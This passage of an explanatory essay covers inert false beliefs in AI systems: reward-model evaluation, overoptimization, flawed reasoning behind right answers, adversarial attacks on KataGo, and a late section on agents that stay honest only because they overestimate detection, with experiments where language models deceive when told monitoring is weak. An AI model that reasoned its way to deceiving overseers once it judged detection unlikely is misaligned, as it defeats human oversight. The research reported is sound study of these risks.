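Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks answers correctly on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four. Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' benchmark scores with their results in best-of-16 sampling across seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and found a strong correlation of 0.87.

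The benchmark was much less useful for predicting training results. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse ones because they had a different base model from the language model being trained. An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), had found that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

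The difference between the two uses makes sense if many errors concern unusual answers, because best-of-16 chooses only among answers that the starting model already gives fairly often, whereas training can make a rare answer common. But Razin and colleagues found a second reason, the size of the differences between scores. They trained reward models on different mixtures of answers from the starting model and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made one with perfect rankings by shrinking the differences between the ground-truth reward's scores.

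| Reward model | Accuracy on starting model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on starting model's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The reward model with perfect rankings improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones. Training raises the probability of answers that score above average, so it has little effect when all the likely answers have nearly the same score. On UltraFeedback, after one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores, −0.51 with accuracy, and 0.94 with a measure combining the two. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which was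 perfectly accurate by design, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule.

Scores squeezed too close together are false beliefs about how much better one answer is than another. They are inert in best-of-n, which uses only the ranking, but they slow down reinforcement learning. A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on where the test answers come from. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on the dataset's answers but low accuracy on the starting model's answers tended to work poorly for training, and that training against them often ended up lowering true quality.

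### Scoring every possible answer

Researchers can check how a reward model scores very short answers without needing a language model to produce those answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of text, and each model's vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

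They then used a similar question to score about 7,500 people, things and concepts that website visitors had ranked in 1.8 million paired comparisons. The rank correlation between two reward models averaged 0.55, which means they agreed on the order of about 78 percent of pairs. Their correlation with the human ranking averaged 0.29, or agreement on about 65 percent of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it about 320th. One reward model ranked "Sports bra" first. People ranked "Black people" about 200th and the reward models ranked it about 6,600th, possibly because training against offensive content had lowered the scores of any reference to certain groups.

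The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and the greatest thing ever is partly a matter of taste, so a reward model that disagrees with them isn't always mistaken. Disagreement among the reward models is stronger evidence of error. All ten ranked high on the same benchmark, yet when two of them order a pair of answers differently, at least one must be wrong about what people prefer. A language model would almost never give most of these answers, so its outputs wouldn't show which reward models are wrong.

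### Comparing reward functions without training a policy

When the true reward is known, researchers can measure how far a learned reward is from it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC for this purpose. It first removes differences that can't change which policy is best. For single answers to one prompt, that means subtracting the average from all the scores. In tasks with many steps, it also removes bonuses for entering a state that are canceled by an equal charge for leaving it. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards and converts it to

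√((1 − ρ) / 2).

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

EPIC requires a positive weight on every state and action, but the distance it gives depends heavily on the weights chosen. In the medicine example, using the starting probabilities as weights meets this requirement because the forgery's probability is above zero. The correlation is then 0.99997 and the distance only 0.004. With equal weights on the four answers, the correlation is 0.04 and the distance is 0.69, almost as large as for unrelated rewards.

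The 2020 paper proves that EPIC bounds the regret of optimal policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy, and that EPIC gives no bound on worst-case regret as they measure it. Their STARC distances remove more of the harmless differences than EPIC does, rescale both reward functions to the same size, and then measure how far apart they are. A small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret however the policy is optimized, and a large one means high regret is possible. Unlike EPIC, STARC requires knowing how actions change the environment.

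Calculating either distance requires the true reward for answers the system never gives. Researchers can supply it in a small simulated environment. For a chatbot, people would have to judge a sample of answers from well outside its usual output, and the result would depend on the sample.

### Fresh comparisons during training

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes. Of 1,000 random pairs from the β = 0.1 policy, about 59 would pair a forged answer with a thorough one, and people would almost always reject the forged one. In 1,000 pairs from the starting model, there would most likely be no forged answers. Refitting the reward model on the new pairs would correct the score of 9, but further training might then lead the language model to another rare answer whose score is too high.

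Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth. In each round, they collected comparisons for 1,000 instructions, refitted a much smaller reward model and trained the language model again. Overoptimization tended to shrink with each round. In most versions of the method, the gains faded after the third round, and every version still had a little overoptimization after the fourth.

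An alternative that needs no new comparisons is to reuse the old ones, giving more weight to those whose answers the current policy has made more likely. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that this improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can't help with the forgery if none of the old comparisons includes one.

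New comparisons help even less with the underrated response, the one that asks about other medicines. The new policy almost never gives it, so the new pairs won't include it, while the original 100,000 comparisons would have included it about twice. Wolf and colleagues got by far their best results when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. They didn't test whether underrated answers were the reason, but a developer who discards the old data loses the only evidence about answers that training has since eliminated.

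## What do language models get wrong about options they pass over?

A language model answering a multiple-choice question picks one option and passes over the rest, and the examiner usually marks only the pick. Four options can be ranked from most to least plausible in 24 ways, and the 6 rankings that put the right option first all earn full marks. With ten options, 362,880 rankings earn full marks. A model can even answer correctly without recognizing the right option, if it knows enough to rule out the others.

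### Elimination tests

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, tested models on rejecting options as well as selecting them. They took 500 questions from each of four commonsense and science datasets and cut each to one right and one wrong option. The models had to pick the right option in one version of the task and the wrong option in the other. Both versions require the same knowledge because there are only two options.

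Every model was worse at picking the wrong option than the right one on all four question sets. Models with 7 or 13 billion parameters often scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. For GPT-3.5 and the largest Falcon model, asking for the wrong option and asking for the right one led to the same answer 69.4 to 91.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.8 to 98.5 percent when the researchers asked for the right option twice.

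Much of this gap probably came from confusion about the task. Many of the failed explanations gave reasons why the selected option was right. Scoring well below chance at finding the wrong option also requires some information about which option is right. The gap was also smaller for larger models, and all the models tested are now obsolete.

Newer tests remove the right option and check whether the model rejects all the remaining ones. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this with 1,118 mathematics questions that originally had ten options. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and explained that a wrong choice would lose a point while abstaining would leave the score unchanged. To exclude questions a model couldn't solve, they separately analyzed those it had answered correctly in every run of the original test.

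Even on those questions, GPT-5 picked a wrong option 10.2 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4 percent of the time. The lowest rates were about 9 percent, and the highest was 45.5 percent, for GPT-4.1-nano. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, but warning the models that there might be no valid option mattered much more. Without the warning, the rate for Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 9.1 to 31.2 percent.

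These models seemed to know the right answer but accepted a different one, possibly because they knew the right answer only roughly. Someone who estimates 17 × 24 as "a bit over 400" can pick 408 from a list that also contains 308 and 508. If 418 replaces 408, the same estimate isn't precise enough to rule out 418. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) found a pattern that fits this explanation in a system called Jev. Jev was worst at rejecting lists with no right answer when the problem required arithmetic, and the difficulty disappeared when it could look up the value.

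Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain by ruling out the few wrong options written for each question. They combined all 20 options from five questions about the same passage into one list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognizes the right answers should score just as well on this version, because they are all still in the list.

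On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 95.5 to 92.3 percent, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 70.4 to 46.7 percent. The longer list of options didn't cause these drops, since every text model did at least as well as on the original questions when the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers to questions about other passages. Much more of the weaker models' original scores had therefore come from eliminating wrong options.

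Eltahir and colleagues also deleted two of the five right answers from each list. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights still answered 87 to 100 percent of the affected questions, compared with 17 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The format explains part of this, since the models' rates were between 10 and 56 percent on ordinary multiple-choice versions of the same questions, with "none of these" as a listed option. The models also answered with little or no written reasoning, which may have made rejection harder.

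A model can choose "none of the above" without knowing what is wrong with the other options. In *RealFin* (2026), "none of the above" was the right answer to finance questions that left out necessary information. Several models chose it more than 85 percent of the time but gave a correct explanation only 8 to 30 percent of the time.

### Wrong reasons for rejecting a wrong answer

The most direct evidence about rejected options comes from a medical exam. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters questions from the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialty training. Each model had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting every option. A larger language model then compared those reasons with physicians' explanations for 108 questions.

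The weakest model, Qwen3-8B, gave a clinically unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option in 38 percent of its correct answers. The other three models did so in 13 to 19 percent of theirs. The models were just as confident in these answers as in the correct answers with sound reasons.

One question described a former smoker with lung disease whose fingertips had recently become swollen, a sign called clubbing. MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis on the grounds that fibrosis doesn't usually cause clubbing, when it is a classic cause. The physician rejected fibrosis because the clubbing had appeared too suddenly. If the model really holds this false belief about fibrosis, it didn't change the answer here, but it could lead to a wrong diagnosis for a patient whose clubbing developed slowly.

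The percentages are probably too high. No physician checked the grading, and the grader sometimes misread valid reasons for rejecting a negatively worded option. Asking for reasons also changed the models' answers. Gemma-3-27B got 77 percent of the questions right when it gave only an answer and 62 percent when it had to explain every option. Its explanations may therefore be poor evidence of how it chooses when it isn't asked to explain.

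### A route planner without a coherent map

Planning a route seems to require more knowledge than picking from a list, since one wrong turn can ruin the route. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how much a good route planner needs to know about the streets. They built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments, and generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each route was a line of text with the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained language models from scratch to predict the next direction.

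One training set contained only shortest routes, a second contained routes that would be shortest in hypothetical traffic, and a third contained random walks through the streets. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96 to 99 percent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time.

Almost every turn was legal too, but that is weak evidence that the model learned a correct map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

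They therefore tested longer sequences of turns. Two routes that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, and the *compression* score measures how well a model follows this rule. If two routes have reached different places or have different destinations, some continuations should be possible from only one of them. *Distinction recall* is the share of those differences that the model gets right. A perfect map scores 1 on both.

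The last test added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's direction with another legal one that kept the destination reachable.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
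| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1 percent chance of a detour at each step, about a third of them would include at least one. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make this model fail. Its training data contained only efficient trips, with few examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

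The model trained on random walks handled detours well, but its map was also incoherent. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from 6,400 of the model's routes, adding a false street only when the real streets couldn't account for a route. The reconstructed map included streets labeled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they took correct routes and mislabeled turns at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

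An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a planner fragile. Varied training helped here, as varied starting positions helped AlphaZero. It is also unclear whether the models had false beliefs about the streets. A driver with a wrong map would make the same mistake at an intersection whichever route they took to it. The low compression scores show that these models often treated the same place differently depending on the route they had taken, which suggests they had no single map rather than a false one.

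### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A second experiment used planets instead of streets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions of their positions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. The true force is proportional to

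m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them.

A program searched for the formula that best described the model's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled the true law. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

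This doesn't show that the original model believed in a false law of gravity. A model can predict planetary positions without using forces, as Johannes Kepler did with ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained the orbits with forces. Training a model on forces for the first time tests how readily it learns about them, and the strange formulas may describe guesses it had never needed to make.

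The failure is also not inherent to transformers, the type of network used. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave the model positions as continuous numbers instead of dividing each axis into 7,000 bins, added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up, and limited how many past positions the model could use. The model fitted ellipses when it had a long history, but developed internal representations of the forces when it had only the most recent positions.

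Vafa and colleagues found a clearer case of a harmless error in the board game Othello. They trained models on lists of moves, and then to reconstruct the board. They report that even when the reconstructed board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A model that only has to predict legal moves can still do so correctly with such a board.

### False steps behind right answers

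When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can check the steps as well as the final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one model on grade-school mathematics by rewarding only correct final answers, and another by having it imitate worked solutions. The two models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 23.5 and 22.3 percent. But 19.8 percent of the first model's correct answers had at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4 percent of the second's.

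Human raters often disagreed about the steps, so the difference between the two figures is uncertain. The first figure was 7.9 percent when both raters had to object and 31.7 percent when one objection was enough. The second was 4.8 percent and 18.0 percent under the same rules. The best method in the study, which also used a reward model to choose among solutions, reduced the rate to 3.4 percent.

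Recent models still often make false steps on harder problems. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult problems. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16 percent) contained a false step. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to check Nemotron-3-super's solutions to the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per solution when the answer was right, 0.17 of them fatal to the argument, and 4.86 when the answer was wrong, 2.31 of them fatal.

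Automatic checks can miss many such errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), which tests models on engineering problems, two checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in correct answers.

The number of flawed steps in a model's reasoning doesn't show how many false beliefs it holds. *GRACE* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of solutions with a step unfaithful to the supplied text still reached the right answer. In some of these, the model used a remembered fact instead of the text, and that fact may well have been true. In others, the model corrected its mistake before answering, so its answer didn't rely on the false statement.

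Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 errors they found by each one's role in the solution. Eight were in lines of reasoning that the model was only exploring or later repaired, and seven were side remarks. Another seven were slips in calculation that didn't affect the answer. Only two undermined the argument for the answer.

In one of those two, the model had to count how many of a set of values were below 14. It wrongly argued that two of the values were exactly equal. This error affected its reasoning but not its count, because the two values are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14. If the limit had been 11.82, the model would have had to count both or neither, and either answer would have been wrong.

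A side remark is different because the model doesn't use it to reach the answer. Neither error is a false belief about a rejected option, since these physics questions didn't come with a list of options. MedGemma's claim about pulmonary fibrosis is closer to one, because the model gave it as its reason for rejecting a particular diagnosis, though the stated reason may not be the real one.

### Stated reasons and what predicts the choice

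Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether the reasons models give match the ones that best explain their choices. They had four families of models choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. Along with each choice, the models named the attribute that mattered most.

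From 400 such problems per topic, the researchers estimated a weight for each attribute. They multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options' ratings, added up the results, and converted the total into a probability. For example, suppose the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1 for safety and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is two levels better on efficacy and one level better on durability, while drug B is two levels safer. The total in favor of A is

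3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5,

which corresponds to an 82 percent chance of choosing A. Efficacy contributes the most, so it is the inferred reason for passing over B. If the model says that durability decided it, the stated and inferred reasons differ.

On new problems, this method predicted 80.4 percent of the choices, but the reason it inferred matched the stated reason only 61.0 percent of the time. Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were nearly equal (42 percent of cases) than when one attribute clearly dominated (11 percent).

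Freedman and Toni tested which reason had more influence by removing the information about one attribute at a time in 314 cases where the two reasons differed. Removing the attribute given by the inferred reason changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the stated reason. The stated reasons were therefore less accurate guides to the choices, but still relevant. The experiment shows that models can misreport why they rejected an option. It does not show that they had false beliefs about the option, because the prompts gave them all the ratings.

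### Ignorance, false belief or invention

A claim like MedGemma's has at least three possible explanations. The model may have no settled belief about whether pulmonary fibrosis causes clubbing. It may have a stable false belief that fibrosis doesn't cause it. Or it may have the correct belief and have made up the reason because the prompt required one.

An evaluator could start by asking about fibrosis and clubbing in 20 different ways, each in a new conversation. The true answer should be "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so that a habit of saying "no" doesn't look like a belief. The evaluator could then present new patients for whom the right diagnosis depends on knowing that fibrosis can cause clubbing. In the clearest cases, the results would be:

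| Explanation | Correct answers out of 20 | Diagnosis of the new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | About 10 | No consistent use of the clubbing |
| Stable false belief | Close to 0 | Treats clubbing as evidence against fibrosis |
| Invented reason | Close to 20 | Treats clubbing as compatible with fibrosis |

A model that guessed independently each time would get four or fewer of 20 answers right about 0.6 percent of the time. But a model's guesses may not be independent, since the same misleading association could affect all 20. So the evaluator also needs the diagnoses, which show whether the model uses the belief. A later section considers whether models' stated probabilities guide their decisions and whether their internal states can help.

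The exam study can't distinguish these explanations, because Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues collected each model's reasons only once per question. A single reply is weak evidence of a stable belief. When Freedman and Toni repeated and rearranged the same problem, pairs of replies gave the same choice 73 percent of the time and the same reason 62 percent of the time.

The new conversations are necessary because an invented claim can start to influence a model once the model has written it down. If MedGemma has written that fibrosis doesn't cause clubbing, that sentence becomes part of the input for its next answer. It may then repeat the claim or base a diagnosis on it, even if it would have answered correctly in a new conversation.

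## What happens when the environment changes?

An *environment shift* is a change in the available options, their payoffs, the goal or the other players after a system's training or testing. It can make the system act on a previously inert false belief.

Suppose route A closes. The delivery robot estimates B at 2 and C at 6, so it takes C and receives 4. Route B would have given it 7. If the robot has stopped learning, it repeats this mistake and receives 3 less than it could have on every trip.

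A robot that still learns does no better. After one trip along C, it lowers its estimate for C from 6 to the correct value, 4. That is still higher than the 2 it expects from B, so it keeps taking C and never finds out that its belief about B is false. The belief, which was inert while A was open, has become a learning trap. If A reopens, the robot returns to A and the belief is inert again.

The fleet manager would see the reward fall from 10 to 4 and would probably blame the closure. Half of that drop is unavoidable, because the best remaining route gives only 7. The false belief about B causes the other half, but the log doesn't separate the two.

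### Changes that make the error matter

Other changes to the options or payoffs can have similar effects. In the table, the robot knows about any change to A and about the bonus, and it corrects its estimate for C after driving there.

| Change | Best route | Robot's first choice | Robot's lasting choice | Lasting loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closes | B, for 7 | C, for 4 | C, for 4 | 3 |
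| Roadworks reduce A to 5 | B, for 7 | C, for 4 | A, for 5 | 2 |
| The operator pays a bonus of 5 for avoiding the school on A | B, for 12 | C, for 9 | A, for 10 | 2 |
| B improves to 12 | B, for 12 | A, for 10 | A, for 10 | 2 |

The bonus is a change of goal. The roads are the same as before, but the operator now cares about something else.

Another player can also cause the change deliberately. If A closes by chance on 1 percent of mornings, the false belief causes an average loss of 0.03 per trip. A rival courier who knows about the error can raise the average loss to 3 by blocking A every morning.

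Correcting one false belief but not another can also do harm. Suppose a second robot underrates both rejected routes by 5, so it estimates B at 2 and C at −1. If A closed, this robot would correctly take B. Now an engineer corrects only the estimate for C, raising it to 4. The robot has fewer false beliefs, but it would now take C, the worse route, if A closed.

Earlier sections described similar changes. A single detour usually made the taxi-route model fail, and optimizing more strongly against a reward model can make a rare, overrated answer common.

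In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained an attacker to remove legal actions from game-playing agents. In the largest of several small poker games, an agent's average result was −0.09 per hand with all its actions, −0.63 when actions were removed at random and −3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove. In a chase on a grid, always removing "up" made almost no difference because the agent found another way around. Removals that depended on the agent's position lowered its average reward from 0.70 to −0.58.

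These losses also reflect both the value of the missing option and the effect of any mistakes about the remaining ones. Kujur's agents kept learning while the attacker removed their actions, so the missing options probably account for much of the damage. In the simplest game, each decision has only two actions, so removing one leaves no choice for a false belief to affect.

### The attack on KataGo

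The best-documented case of a player steering a system into its own errors involves KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself and, like AlphaZero, combines a policy output, a value output and a tree search.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it.

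KataGo badly misjudged these positions, typically putting its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of a game. That estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The adversary was otherwise weak and lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

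Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting this weakness. The error had therefore been close to inert. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later research on the attack, KataGo's developer explains that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them well.

Trying an overrated option usually exposes the error, as it did for the robot on route C. But overrating a ring hurts KataGo only if its opponent plays the moves that capture it, and in self-play the opponent is a copy that makes the same error. Correcting the error takes both an unusual position and an unusual reply, so it resembles the false belief about the river in Hammurabi's law.

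### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only a little search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it started winning again.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives the adversaries' results against each network. A *visit* is one try in the tree search, so more visits mean more search per move.

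| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network with the passing rule | No search | 100% |
| 2022 network with the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| 2022 network without the rule | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 network without the rule | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 network without the rule | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
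| May 2023 network, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 network, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 network, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't form a single trend, because the researchers trained new adversaries against the later networks. The figures for 1 million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each. The true rate at 10 million could plausibly be between 58 and 84 percent, so the drop from 82 to 72 percent may be due to chance. More search clearly helped KataGo overall, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

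The defenses made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, though only 4 percent at 4,096. To a human, the new ring positions looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend. KataGo had corrected its errors about some rings but still had similar errors about others.

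Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule changes. In more than 99.9 percent of positions, the choice of repetition rule doesn't affect the best move or the value, so ignoring it is almost always harmless. The adversary using this attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

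The vision transformer's losses suggest that the usual type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation, because playing against an identical opponent gives a program little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions. Network design can still affect how severe the problem is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a mixed design that reduced an adversary's success rate from 70.4 to 23.9 percent.

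In August 2026, the KataGo project added transformer networks to its main training run, after finding them stronger and more efficient than its earlier models. Its announcements report no tests against ring attacks. The earlier results give little reason to expect the switch alone to fix the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

### Other opponents and partners

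KataGo wasn't the first program of this kind to lose to a trained adversary. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) fixed one player's policy and used reinforcement learning to find the best reply to it. Wang and colleagues report that this method beat a replica of AlphaZero in 90 percent of games when the replica used no search and 65 percent when it used 800 visits.

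The same method shows how much of an agent's weakness an ordinary match can miss. In Leduc poker, a small card game, one agent lost an average of 0.72 per game to a strong opponent that wasn't specifically trying to exploit it, but would have lost about 2.4 per game to the best possible reply to its policy. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found a similar discrepancy in the card game Legends of Code and Magic, where agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. That comparison used only one training run per agent.

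A new partner can also expose a false assumption. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a policy for a coin-collecting game scored 240 when it played with copies of itself. It had learned to rely on players moving clockwise around each other. The researchers found another player that broke this pattern without simply sabotaging the game, and the score fell to 4.6.

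### When the system's own policy is the change

Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past data may disappear when a government changes policy to exploit the pattern, because people's expectations change too. *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) connects this argument to beliefs that fit everything observed under the old policy.

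For example, suppose that in some country

unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in percent. The public expects 2 percent inflation, and actual inflation varies by chance between 1 and 3 percent. Unemployment therefore varies between 7 and 5 percent. The central bank concludes that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by one point, however high inflation goes and however long it lasts.

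This belief is inert while the bank aims for 2 percent inflation. Then the bank raises inflation to 6 percent, expecting unemployment to fall to 2 percent. Once the public expects 6 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 percent, and inflation is still high. More data from the earlier period wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the public expected 2 percent inflation throughout it.

### Honesty that depends on a false belief

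A false belief can also make a system behave well. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that chooses between honesty, which has a guaranteed payoff, and deception, whose payoff depends on whether anyone detects it. The agent knows the payoffs but not the chance of detection.

Suppose honesty pays 4, undetected deception pays 10 and detected deception pays −10. If the agent believes that the chance of detection is p, it expects deception to pay

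10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 10 − 20p.

Deception yields more than 4 on average when p is below 0.3. An agent that believes p is 0.5 expects deception to yield 0, so it stays honest. If the true chance is 0.1, deception would yield 8 on average. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent that never deceives gets no evidence about the risk of detection, so honest behavior can't correct this belief.

This is a learning trap for the agent, which earns 4 when it could earn 8. The people it deals with are better off while the trap lasts. An evaluator who looks only at outcomes can't distinguish this agent from one that values honesty for its own sake.

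The agent might learn the truth by reading a description of the monitoring system or by trying deception. Suppose it starts by considering every chance of detection from 0 to 1 equally likely, so its average estimate is 1/2. That estimate falls to 1/3 after one undetected deception and to 1/4 after two. Deception now looks worthwhile, so the agent has a reason to continue.

In the model, the agent's long-run behavior depends on which beliefs it can hold. If it can't believe the risk of being caught is below the threshold, it always stays honest. If it can't believe the risk is above the threshold, it keeps deceiving however often people catch it. If it can hold beliefs on both sides of the threshold, it may stay honest, but this isn't guaranteed. The main theorem assumes that honesty is actually the better strategy, which is not true in the example. A supplementary remark covers such cases,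 where an agent that can hold beliefs on both sides may discover that the risk is low and settle on deception.

In a narrower set of experiments, Xu and colleagues had six language models play a game in which honesty scored 10, successful deception 100 and detected deception −100, so honesty scored higher on average when the chance of detection was above a threshold of 0.45. They used system prompts to give the models different beliefs about that chance and varied its true value from 0 to 1 over 50 rounds. Models told the risk was very low deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, and those told it was very high almost never did, even when detection was impossible. Models given a wide range of beliefs deceived less as the true risk rose, but often kept deceiving above the threshold.

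This shows that a stated belief about detection can outweigh evidence from the game. But the models may have been just following their prompts, and the experiments don't show that any deployed model is honest because it overestimates the risk of detection. The theory also assumes that the agent learns only from its own actions and that there are some beliefs it cannot hold. A language model can also learn about monitoring by reading, and it is unclear whether training could make it unable to hold a belief.

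Developers can rely less on the false belief by changing the real incentives. If they raise the true chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent's belief becomes correct. They could instead lower the payoff for undetected deception from 10 to 5. With a detection rate of 0.1, deception would then have an average payoff of 3.5, so even an agent that knew the truth would do better by being honest.

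### When is an inert error worth correcting?

A fleet manager might object that errors which change no choices don't matter. Finding them costs money, and A may never close. For the delivery robot, the earlier calculation gave a cost of 300 for testing B 100 times. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that A closes permanently right after the tests, with N decisions remaining. Knowing B's true value would then gain 3 per decision, so the tests are worthwhile if

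0.1 × 3 × N > 300,

which means that N must be more than 1,000. A rarer closure raises this number, and a cheaper test lowers it. Nine tests cost only 27, and with the variation in rewards assumed earlier, they have about a 96 percent chance of giving B an average above C's true value of 4. Ignoring the small chance that they fail, the break-even points are:

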